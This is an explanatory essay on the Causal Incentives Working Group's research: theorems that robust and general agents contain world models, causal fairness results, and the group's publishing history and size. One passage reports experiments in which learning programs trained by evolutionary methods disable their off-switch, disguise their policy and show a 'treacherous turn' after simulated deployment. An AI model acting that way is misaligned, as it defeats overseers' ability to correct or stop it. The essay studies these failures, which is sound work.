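The good regulator theorem of 1970 shows only that some optimal controller responds to each state in a fixed way. A controller that does the same thing in every state would qualify, so the theorem doesn't prove that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, although people often cite it for that claim. The 2024 theorem has a much clearer link to knowledge of the environment, and the forum post *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* calls it the "Causal Good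 Regulator Theorem".

### Reading a probability off a switch

Richens and Everitt illustrate their proof with two hidden yes-or-no variables. These could be diseases, X and Y, in patients whose doctor must decide whether to prescribe a painkiller. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the painkiller is worth 3 to a patient with Y and −1 to a patient without Y, whether or not they have X, and that prescribing nothing is worth 0. An observer wants to know p, the proportion of patients who would have Y if X were cured in everyone.

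The observer asks the doctor about a series of imaginary wards. In each ward, an earlier treatment has cured X in everyone and has also cured Y in a randomly chosen share of the patients. If q is the share whose Y was left alone, the proportion who still have Y is pq. The painkiller's expected utility is then 3pq − (1 − pq) = 4pq − 1, so it is worth prescribing when pq is more than 0.25. If the doctor starts to prescribe at q = 0.625, the observer can conclude that p = 0.25/0.625 = 0.4. (If p were below 0.25, the doctor would never prescribe, and the observer would have to use wards where some patients had been given Y.)

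The observer next asks about wards where everyone has X. Suppose the doctor starts to prescribe at q = 0.3125, which gives a proportion of 0.8. Giving people X doubles the frequency of Y, so X causes Y. If Y caused X, the two switching points would be the same, because changing X wouldn't affect Y. Hospital records showing that the diseases tend to occur together couldn't show which one causes the other.

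The observer can still learn a lot from a doctor who makes small mistakes. If the doctor's regret is at most 0.1, the first switch could come anywhere from q = 0.5625 to q = 0.6875, so the observer's first estimate would lie between 0.36 and 0.44. The second estimate would lie between 0.73 and 0.89. These ranges are far enough apart to show that X causes Y, but the observer could miss a much weaker effect.

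In larger graphs, the proof works backwards from the utility. Once the observer knows the probabilities for the variables nearest the utility, they fix everything except one variable further upstream, find a switching point and solve for the one unknown probability. Kenton and colleagues' search for agents also holds all other variables fixed to isolate direct effects, but in this proof the observer only has to measure the agent's decision, not the upstream variable.

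Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables. When the limit on regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the method identified the arrow's direction correctly about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents were simulated decision rules with errors added, so the test shows that the method tolerates mistakes, but it doesn't show that trained systems meet the theorem's conditions.

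### Agents that can pursue many goals

The 2024 theorem does not cover agents that act repeatedly and change their surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a related theorem for such agents in *General agents contain world models*, listed in the conference proceedings as *General agents need world models*. Their theorem is about pursuing many goals in one environment, rather than one objective in many environments.

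The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. In each state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state and doesn't randomise. A world model is a set of estimates of the transition probabilities.

A goal is a sequence of subgoals, each of which the agent must achieve now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also offer a choice between sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

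Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of any such agent determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001. Even an agent with a failure rate of δ = 0.9 must have a fairly accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals, since the limit is again 0.075 at depth 901. For a rare event with P = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, however, the error at depth 1,001 can be as large as 0.0015, which is more than the probability itself. A capable agent may therefore know little about rare accidents, which could be what a safety analyst most needs to know.

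The extraction procedure asks the agent to bet. Recall the mouse on ice, which goes the way it chose with probability 0.75. To recover that number, an observer gives the mouse a goal with two alternatives:

- begin by choosing left, and then succeed at most k times in 20 attempts to go right from the middle square;
- begin by choosing right, and then succeed more than k times in those 20 attempts.

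The mouse's first choice shows which alternative it is betting on. For k = 14, the chance of at most k successes is 0.38, so the best first choice is right. For k = 15, the chance is 0.59, so the best choice is left. The observer takes the k at which the mouse switches to left, here 15, subtracts one half and divides by 20, which gives 0.725. A mouse with a failure rate of 0.3 might still choose right at k = 15, because the chance of more than 15 successes is 0.41, just over 70% of 0.59. The estimate would then be 0.775.

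The observer repeats this for every combination of state, action and next state. More attempts give a finer estimate, so deeper goals reveal more. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the next step needs no world model. It has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely any action is to succeed.

They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities for some of these agents.

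| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Goals up to depth 50 | Goals up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition, but the procedure still recovered good models from the more experienced agents. Increasing the depth beyond 50 helped little, probably because most of the remaining error came from the agent itself.

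According to an appendix to the paper, these agents already had explicit world models, which they learned from experience and used for planning. The procedure used only the agents' choices. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a world model from the choices of an agent known to have one, but it doesn't test whether a network trained without an explicit model acquires one.

### A valve or a gauge

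The 2025 theorem recovers much less causal knowledge than the 2024 one. An observer can use it to learn what the agent's actions lead to, but not how variables within the same state affect each other. In the example of the radiator and the dial that always agrees with it, an agent that has to reach various combinations of the two needs to know how its actions change them. It doesn't need to know whether the dial is a valve or a gauge, unless it also has to cope with someone else turning the dial. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

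This limits incentive analysis with the 2025 model, because an agent gains from being able to set the dial only if the dial is a valve. The 2024 theorem would settle whether it is, but as first proved, it covers only unmediated tasks. In these tasks, no path runs from the decision through the environment to the utility, and an instrumental control incentive over the environment requires such a path. The theorem therefore excludes every task in which an agent could have this incentive over its surroundings.

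Richens and Everitt expected the theorem to extend to mediated tasks, since the restriction to unmediated tasks served mainly to simplify the proofs. *An Illustrated Summary* reports a way to relax one of the main assumptions "without much trouble". *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, which, judging by its title, extends the theorem to mediated tasks.

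### Whether real systems are capable enough

The 2024 theorem requires low regret under every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable, including variables the agent can't see. Real systems are unlikely to be that robust. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that handles fewer shifts would still reveal part of the causal model, but they don't prove it.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that ordinary training produces such an agent. Suppose a model learns to predict labels from features using a large set of labelled examples. The examples alone generally aren't enough to determine whether the labels cause the features or the reverse, so without further data or assumptions the model can't adapt to every shift in either. Whoever trains the agent therefore still faces the difficulty of learning causal structure.

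Two papers from 2026 weaken the conditions of the 2025 theorem. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the limit on an agent's worst failure with a limit on its average regret over a set of test goals, and allows the agent to randomise. This is closer to real systems, which may do well overall but fail badly at a few tasks. The conclusion also holds only on average, so some of the recovered probabilities may be far off. Nayebi stresses that success on a set of tests requires an agent to learn only the distinctions those tests depend on.

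*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state. It also allows random choices, as long as the failure rate is below one half. For agents that don't randomise, it shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough. This greatly reduces the number of goals an agent must handle, and the error shrinks faster as the goal depth n increases, in proportion to (log n)/n.

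Cifuentes finds it odd that the result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals in the proof have no deadline, so an agent can achieve them as well as possible by wandering at random after its first move, a bet that is the only step requiring knowledge. It may reach its goal without noticing. A penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. If the goals referred to what the agent observes instead of hidden states, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could be optimal without knowing anything about the world.

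Nayebi avoids part of this problem by asking agents to predict what they will observe. Bets at even odds aren't enough to recover the probabilities of those observations, because a perfect agent's choices reveal only whether each event is more likely than not. An observer can estimate them by offering the agent a choice between betting on an event and entering a lottery with known odds, and then varying the odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and a perfect agent, the root-mean-square error in the estimated probabilities is at most 0.05.

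### Getting the model out

Richens and colleagues say their procedure needs only an agent's choices, not its weights. This is their reply to the concern that a model might be useless to an analyst if it exists only as a pattern across billions of weights. The procedure works even if a company keeps its system's internals secret, and it applies to every agent that meets the conditions, whereas probes have to be fitted to a particular network.

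The method requires a large number of questions. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. One with 20 yes-or-no variables has about a million states, and so about a trillion probabilities for each action. Richens and colleagues leave more scalable methods to future work. The analyst must also supply the list of states, which is a large part of the problem for a system that deals with people's opinions.

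The theorem shows that a policy contains enough information to reconstruct the model. It doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, or where in the network to look for it. The procedure can also underestimate what an agent knows. An agent that understands its environment but plans badly would make poor bets, so a probe might find knowledge that the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal.

Richens and colleagues offer a variant that recovers the agent's beliefs instead of the facts. It assumes the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model of the world, whether or not that model is right. This may suit incentive analysis better, because a recommender that wrongly believes it can't change users' opinions has no reason to try, even if the true diagram shows that it can.

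With either version, an analyst can extract a model only from an agent that already exists. That is too late for one of the group's original aims, which was to rule out dangerous incentives before training. The analyst could still use the model to redesign that agent's objective or study its successor, provided the environment stays much the same.

### What no experiment can recover

Some of the group's definitions need more information than the theorems can supply. Suppose two treatments each cure half of patients, and a patient who received the first has died. The second would have saved them if the treatments work on opposite halves of patients, but not if they work on the same half. Giving each treatment to large groups would produce the same results in both cases, and a perfect agent that cared only about how many patients recovered would make the same choices.

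Nayebi proves that knowing the exact probabilities of each action's outcomes generally isn't enough to determine what a different action would have led to on the same occasion. That requires an SCM, whose noise terms link the two outcomes. Environments with no randomness are an exception, because there the probabilities fully determine each action's outcome.

Richens and Everitt write that capable agents must have learned models that can support causal methods for intent, harm, deception and incentives. For definitions that rely on counterfactuals, this goes further than their theorem, which yields a causal Bayesian network without the noise terms that counterfactuals need. The 2025 paper makes the more careful claim that world models can support counterfactual reasoning "with additional structural assumptions".

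An analyst can calculate two of the four incentive concepts, value of information and value of control, from a causal Bayesian network. The other two, response incentives and instrumental control incentives, depend on counterfactuals, so an analyst can't always confirm from a recovered model that they are present.

The recovered graph can still help rule out incentives, because the graphical criteria use only the arrows. But the criteria are sound only if the graph has every arrow. The 2024 theorem guarantees that the graph has no false arrows, but a graph recovered from an imperfect agent may be missing weak arrows. The missing effects are small when the agent's regret is small, so an incentive that depends on them may be weak too, but nobody has derived a limit on its strength from the regret.

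## How laboratory and university ties shaped the work and its size

The group published most of its results as conference papers, and most of the authors worked at Google DeepMind or studied at a British university. One view is that these ties made the research more rigorous and brought it expert review and an audience in machine learning. Another is that they drew it towards problems that suit a thesis or a conference paper and away from the hardest questions about safety. Public records show who wrote each paper and where it appeared, but rarely why anyone chose a problem, so most claims about motive are inferences.

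### Where the papers appeared and who led them

The Causal Incentives Working Group lists 20 papers on its website, and ML Anthology lists two more, from 2025. The table gives each paper's first-named author, although three papers have two or three equal lead authors. An asterisk marks an institution inferred from a co-author's affiliation.

| Year | Venue | Subject | First author | Institution |
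|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | None listed | Incentives, first draft | Everitt | DeepMind |
| 2019 | IJCAI workshop | Diagrams of AI safety proposals | Everitt | DeepMind |
| 2020 | None listed | Incentives, second draft | Carey | Oxford |
| 2021 | AAAI | Four incentive concepts | Everitt | DeepMind |
| 2021 | AAAI | Learners whose actions people override | Langlois | DeepMind and Toronto |
| 2021 | AAMAS | Equilibria in multi-agent diagrams | Hammond | Oxford |
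| 2021 | SciPy | The PyCID software | Fox | Oxford |
| 2021 | *Synthese* | Reward tampering | Everitt | DeepMind |
| 2022 | AAAI | Path-specific objectives | Farquhar | Oxford* |
| 2022 | AAAI | Value of information, several decisions | van Merwijk | Oxford* |
| 2022 | AAAI | Fairness | Ashurst | Alan Turing Institute |
| 2022 | NeurIPS | Harm | Richens | DeepMind |
| 2023 | *Artificial Intelligence* | Discovering agents | Kenton | DeepMind |
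| 2023 | *Artificial Intelligence* | Causal games | Hammond | Oxford |
| 2023 | UAI | Safe shutdown | Carey | Oxford |
| 2023 | NeurIPS | Deception | Ward | Imperial |
| 2023 | TARK (best paper award) | Players with imperfect memory | Fox | Oxford |
| 2023 | Preprint only | Decision theories | MacDermott | Imperial |
| 2024 | AAMAS | Intention | Ward | Imperial |
| 2024 | ICLR (honourable mention, outstanding paper award) | World models in robust agents | Richens | DeepMind |
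| 2025 | ICML | World models in general agents | Richens | DeepMind |
| 2025 | ICML | Predicting agents from behaviour | Bellot | DeepMind* |

AAAI covers all of AI, while NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML are the main machine learning conferences. AAMAS covers research on interacting agents, and TARK covers theories of rationality and knowledge.

Sixteen of the 20 papers on the group's list appeared in a journal or at a main conference. Two of the other four are drafts that *Agent Incentives* replaced, so outside reviewers have seen nearly everything the group still stands by. What the reviewers changed is less clear. The best-documented correction, the renaming of the incentive concepts, began with an objection from Carey and colleagues in 2020. Readers of online forums raised the sharpest doubts about the work's value for safety.

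None of the group's papers appeared at the three main machine learning conferences before 2022. Five have appeared there since, and Richens co-wrote four of them.

The two prizes are good evidence of technical quality, but weaker evidence that collaboration between a company and universities produced that quality. The TARK paper had six authors, none from DeepMind, and the ICLR paper had two, both from DeepMind.

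The table is also evidence against the idea that DeepMind simply pulled the work away from safety. Seven of the 20 listed papers are about a particular safety problem: safety proposals, overrides, reward tampering, path-specific objectives, harm, shutdown and deception. These include four of the eight papers with a first author at DeepMind, and three of the other twelve. The count depends on judgement, and adding the papers on intention and fairness would nearly close the gap. The pattern also reversed over time. From 2023 the papers led from DeepMind were about agency and world models, while Carey and Ward, both doctoral students, led those on shutdown and deception.

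### Problems framed for their audiences

The group often illustrated a general worry about AI with a system that its reviewers would already know. The 2021 AAAI paper used a grade predictor and a content recommender, and in 2022 the group used the recommender again as its main example for path-specific objectives. The group presumably chose the recommender because a machine that manipulates people to achieve its goals can sound like science fiction, while a website that maximises clicks is familiar.

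The work framed as reinforcement learning still addressed the safety problem. Langlois and Everitt asked what a learning program does when people can override its actions or switch it off. Everitt and colleagues explain that the answer depends on what each learning rule assumes about the next action.

Evolutionary methods test whole policies and keep those that score best, so selection reflects every way an override affects the score. Programs trained this way learn both to disable the off-switch and to disguise their policy. Q-learning, a common method, updates its estimates as if the program could always take the best next action, so it ignores overrides and produces neither behavior. SARSA, a related method, learns from the action that comes next. If that means the action the program chose, the result is the same as with Q-learning. If it means the action that took place after any override,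 the program learns to disable the switch but not to disguise its policy.

The researchers confirmed these predictions in small grid worlds. In one, a program had to behave well in a simulation before being deployed. There, the evolutionary methods produced something like a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well only until it is released.

The game theory work had less to do with safety problems. Its example is a shop that charges full or half price depending on its stock, and a customer who buys or walks away. Game theorists usually draw such a game as a tree of every possible sequence of moves. A multi-agent influence diagram can be exponentially smaller, and it shows at a glance that the customer's payoff doesn't depend on the shop's stock once the price is fixed.

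An analyst can also use the diagram to identify an empty threat. Suppose the customer vows to buy only at a discount. The shop shouldn't believe the vow, because a customer who really wants the product is better off buying at full price. The analyst can show this by solving the customer's choice as a separate, smaller game. The tree doesn't allow that separation, because the customer can't see the shop's stock and the shop can't see how much the customer wants the product. The result is useful for a conference on interacting agents, and Everitt and colleagues presented it as a foundation for a later theory of incentives among several agents. Carey still described that theory as future work three years later.

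### How fair labels can yield unfair predictions

Fairness was the subject furthest from the group's starting point. People often say that predictive models become unfair by learning from unfair labels, the recorded outcomes in their training data. In *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) prove that a model can also create a gap between groups that is absent from its labels.

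They compare the gap between two groups' average predictions with the gap between their average labels. With Y for the label, Ŷ for the prediction and a₀ and a₁ for the groups, the introduced total variation (ITV) is

ITV = |E(Ŷ | a₁) − E(Ŷ | a₀)| − |E(Y | a₁) − E(Y | a₀)|

A positive value means that the model has widened the gap.

Requiring yes-or-no predictions can widen the gap between groups. Suppose 80% of male job applicants have a degree in maths and 20% in statistics, and the shares are reversed for women. Mathematicians pass a hiring test 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so men pass only 1.2 percentage points more often than women. A model that sees only the degree and gets credit only for correct yes-or-no answers will predict that every mathematician passes and every statistician fails. It therefore predicts that 80% of men and 20% of women pass, and the ITV is 0.60 − 0.012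 = 0.588. If training instead penalises the squared error, the best predictions are 0.51 and 0.49, and the ITV is zero.

Squared error doesn't always help. In another example, equal numbers of men and women take a music course, and half of each group have high aptitude. In the final exam, 95% of people with high aptitude and 5% of the rest pass, so the labels show no gap between men and women. The model's only input is an earlier test, which is biased against women. Men with high aptitude always pass it, women with high aptitude pass 90% of the time, and everyone else passes 5% of the time. These rates give the following best predictions.

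| | Model doesn't see gender | Model sees gender |
|---|---|---|
| Woman who passed the early test | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| Woman who failed it | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| Man who passed | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Man who failed | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Average for women | 0.480 | 0.500 |
| Average for men | 0.520 | 0.500 |

(The paper prints 0.01 for a man who failed, but the rates in its example give 0.05.) A woman's failure is weaker evidence of low aptitude than a man's, but a model without gender as an input treats the two alike and introduces a gap of 0.04. Adding gender lets the model correct for the biased test.

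The graphical criterion uses the group's existing tools. A diagram permits an incentive to introduce a gap exactly when some input that an optimal model needs is not d-separated from the sensitive attribute. If predicting the average outcome minimizes the loss, as with squared error, the attribute must also be missing from the model's inputs and have value of information. Under such a loss, adding the attribute as an input therefore always removes the incentive.

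This is the reverse of the remedy for the grade predictor, which removed an input. The two papers also use different standards. With gender supplied, a woman who fails the early test gets a prediction of 0.136 and a man with the same result gets 0.050, so the prediction responds to gender and violates the counterfactual standard of *Agent Incentives*. The original model violated it too, because some women who failed would have passed if they had been male.

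Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. Women who passed the early test score slightly lower than before. If the school needs a yes-or-no decision and accepts everyone who scores above 0.5, it accepts everyone who passed the early test, which brings back a gap of five percentage points. Accepting each person at random, with their predicted probability, would avoid that.

The gap can also become harder to see. Suppose two degrees are equally valuable, but human reviewers add a point for men and subtract one for women. A model given only the degree learns to score maths at 5.6 and statistics at 4.4, because most statisticians in this example are women. The total gap between men and women shrinks, but part of the reviewers' bias is now built into how the model scores degrees, a criterion that seems reasonable.

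The team also checked how often a permitted incentive actually occurs, which the group's theorems do not determine. They generated 1,000 random six-variable models that met each criterion. The ITV exceeded 0.01 in 20% of them with yes-or-no scoring, and in 16% with a loss that rewards predicting the average.

The tie to DeepMind plainly contributed to the paper. Silvia Chiappa, a co-author at the company, had already written on causal fairness. The music example adapts one from her earlier work, and the result about supplying gender extends an observation there about linear models. But the paper does not cover systems that resist correction or escape control, the problems that first brought the founders together.

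### Projects that had to fit into a doctorate

The best evidence for the less favourable view comes from Carey, one of those founders, who conceded to Christiano in 2021 that the group hadn't "engaged much on safety issues in the last year". Carey said this was partly because projects "have had to fit within people's PhDs". Carey expected that constraint to continue in the coming year, but thought the group should be able to study safety more now that some of the framework was finished.

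That forecast was roughly right. The papers on path-specific objectives, shutdown and deception all followed within about two years, alongside more work on games and the value of information. Doctoral students were evidently able to work on safety problems, at least once the tools existed.

Carey's thesis contains both kinds of research. One of its three main papers is about what would make it safe to rely on a shutdown button. Another is an attempt to extend the criterion for value of information to diagrams with forgetful agents. Carey calls progress on that criterion "at least mildly relevant" to causal approaches to AI safety, a modest claim for a main paper of a thesis. A gap in a theorem makes a good thesis problem because it can be stated clearly and it is easy to tell when it has been filled. That may be why Carey chose it, though this is an inference. Carey thanks the supervisor,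 Robin Evans, for "the freedom to work on all kinds of projects", so any pressure probably came from the requirements of a thesis rather than from Evans.

Carey's thesis ends by recommending "problem-focused" research, which starts from a safety concern, over "tool-focused" research, and gives the shutdown paper as an example of the problem-focused kind. The paper starts from what could harm the user and arrives at obedience, vigilance and caution, none of which is an incentive concept.

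The advice is sound, but it came from someone who already had the tools. The conditions in the shutdown paper are stated in the causal models that *Agent Incentives* had set out. Path-specific objectives grew out of instrumental control incentives, and Carey credits that work with showing that several apparently separate safety worries, and several proposed solutions, have the same structure. If the group had refused all tool-focused work in 2020, it might have had less to offer on safety in 2022. A stronger criticism is that the group was still proving theorems about value of information long after it had enough theory to study particular dangers.

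### The same work for two readerships

The group published much of its work twice, once for academics and once for people concerned about advanced AI. The 2021 progress report appeared on DeepMind's safety research blog and on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. On 18 August 2022, Kenton and colleagues announced their definition of agency on DeepMind's website, and Kenton also posted the announcement to the forum. The journal version followed in 2023. The tutorial at UAI that year became a series of forum posts.

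The framing of the work varied with its intended readers. The company's announcement opens with the aim of building safe artificial general intelligence, before it introduces any diagrams. Everitt, Fox and colleagues begin *Incentives from a causal perspective*, a post they signed on behalf of the group, with a line from the investor Charlie Munger: "Show me the incentive, and I'll show you the outcome." The fairness paper is about job applicants and insurance customers, and does not mention that two of its authors worked on the control of powerful AI.

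The 2021 progress report drew few responses on the forum, but they were expert. One reader, who had a causality paper forthcoming at UAI, pointed the group to medical research on effects that travel along particular paths. The group replied that the connection was relevant to something it was doing in a different context, and added "that's the benefit of speaking the same language!" Another reader asked whether every game in the framework has an equilibrium free of empty threats. The answer was that one always exists if an agent can coordinate its own decisions with a shared random bit, or if the agents remember enough, but may not exist otherwise. Only four later posts and comments on the forum link to the report.

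The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists no critiques of the group's research, though it lists eight critics of shard theory, a rival account of how agents form goals. It omits Christiano's comments and the forum post on counterfactual incentives, which suggests that disagreement with the group had drawn so little attention that a quick search could miss it.

How later researchers used the work is more informative than a comparison of academic citation and forum link counts, because a citation may be only a courtesy. By mid-2021, other groups had used the diagrams to study whether unambitious agents would try to break out of confinement, and how to make agents indifferent to human intervention. Carey's thesis lists later proposals to measure manipulation and to audit systems for safety. These researchers built on the formal definitions, which forum readers seldom did. This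 suggests that the academic route led to more use of the work, though perhaps only because it reached more people with the training to use it.

### Why the group stayed small

The slides that Richens and Everitt used at ICLR in May 2024 show 13 members and a final empty place labelled "You". The tutorial slides of July 2023 also show 13 members, so a loss of members can't explain the group's size in its first few years. Between the two sets of slides, Shreshth Malik and Reuben Adams left, and Alvin Ånestrand, of Chalmers University in Sweden, and Cristina Gârbacea, of Chicago, joined.

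That slide is also evidence against blaming the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute three weeks earlier. The institute had once given Carey "an intellectual sanctuary at Oxford", in the words of the thesis, but by 2024 the group was recruiting without it. Any harm probably came earlier, from the hiring freeze.

Graduation fits the dates better, since several members took jobs elsewhere around the time they graduated. But doctoral students always leave, and many research groups survive that because a professor takes on new ones. Both of the group's slides list only two people at Google DeepMind, and neither lists any of the professors who supervised its students. Nobody in the group has said publicly that the lack of a professor limited the group, but it is still the most convincing explanation. A company researcher can advise a student but usually can't admit one to a university,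 and the group had no posts for graduates to move into.

The mathematics must have put some people off. The group's reading list starts with a popular book on causality and ends with Pearl's main textbook, described there as "not an easy read". Newcomers also had to learn the literature on AI safety. To make joining easier, the members wrote a tutorial, a plain-language series and software that runs in a web browser, and Ånestrand joined while still a master's student. Difficulty alone doesn't explain why the group stayed much smaller than some others in theoretical computer science, where the material is also hard.

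The shortage of practical uses probably mattered more, because it gave engineers little reason to join. For example, *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a paper on long-lived personal assistants, credits the group with formalising agent incentives but calls the analysis "descriptive", because it predicts what an agent will have reason to do without changing the agent. The paper's own approach is to install an incentive mechanism in a running system and measure whether behaviour changes. Such a project can cite causal influence diagrams without needing anyone who can prove theorems about them.

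Members could also turn to experiments on language models as an alternative. Gârbacea's 2025 paper with Everitt tested whether language models use their full abilities to stack blocks. Arb Research files it under capability evaluations, a field with an estimated 100 or more full-time staff. Arb's 2025 survey has no separate entry for the group under theory, but Arb reorganised the survey's categories that year, so the missing entry is only weak evidence of decline. The change of subject is documented, but not whether it came from curiosity, an employer's priorities or the lack of uses for the older theory.

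The small size that these explanations try to account for may have been quite ordinary. In the 2024 survey, the group had an estimated one to ten full-time equivalents, as did most of the other research programmes in the theory section. Outside the part on cooperation, none had more than ten, and one had half a full-time equivalent. Theoretical research on AI safety was a small field with few jobs, and by that standard a group that drew 13 people to its meetings was doing rather well.

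### Influence beyond the membership

Size may be the wrong measure of the group's influence, since its ideas may have spread through former members and outside researchers without the group needing to grow. In Copenhagen, Jørgensen and colleagues based their account of collective agency on the group's causal games and its definition of an agent. Carey's thesis also mentions an earlier paper on incentivised unfairness, led by Jørgensen, so the connection may have begun with the fairness work.

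The Copenhagen team changed the framework it borrowed by treating a utility as a function of ordinary variables instead of a node of its own. If one agent wants more bicycles in the world and another wants fewer, their utility nodes would be linked by logic, but variables in a causal graph should be linked only by cause and effect. The correction shows that researchers outside the group were using the framework seriously enough to find fault with it, although the third author, Hammond, was a long-standing member.

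Others have used the framework for purposes unrelated to the group's original question. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) draws on the group's influence models and causal games, and notes that economists have been slow to adopt Pearl's methods. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also uses the framework for a different purpose, as does *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, where the diagram also lets people check the reasoning behind an agent's decisions.

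These projects have mostly adopted the notation. Few use the graphical criteria to rule out an incentive before anyone trains a system, although the group first claimed that the criteria could do this, and it was the work's most direct link to safety. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues said they hoped a precise shared language would help researchers reason and communicate about powerful AI systems. That hope is closer to being fulfilled than the plan to design real systems without dangerous incentives, and it depends much less on how many people still attend the group's meetings.
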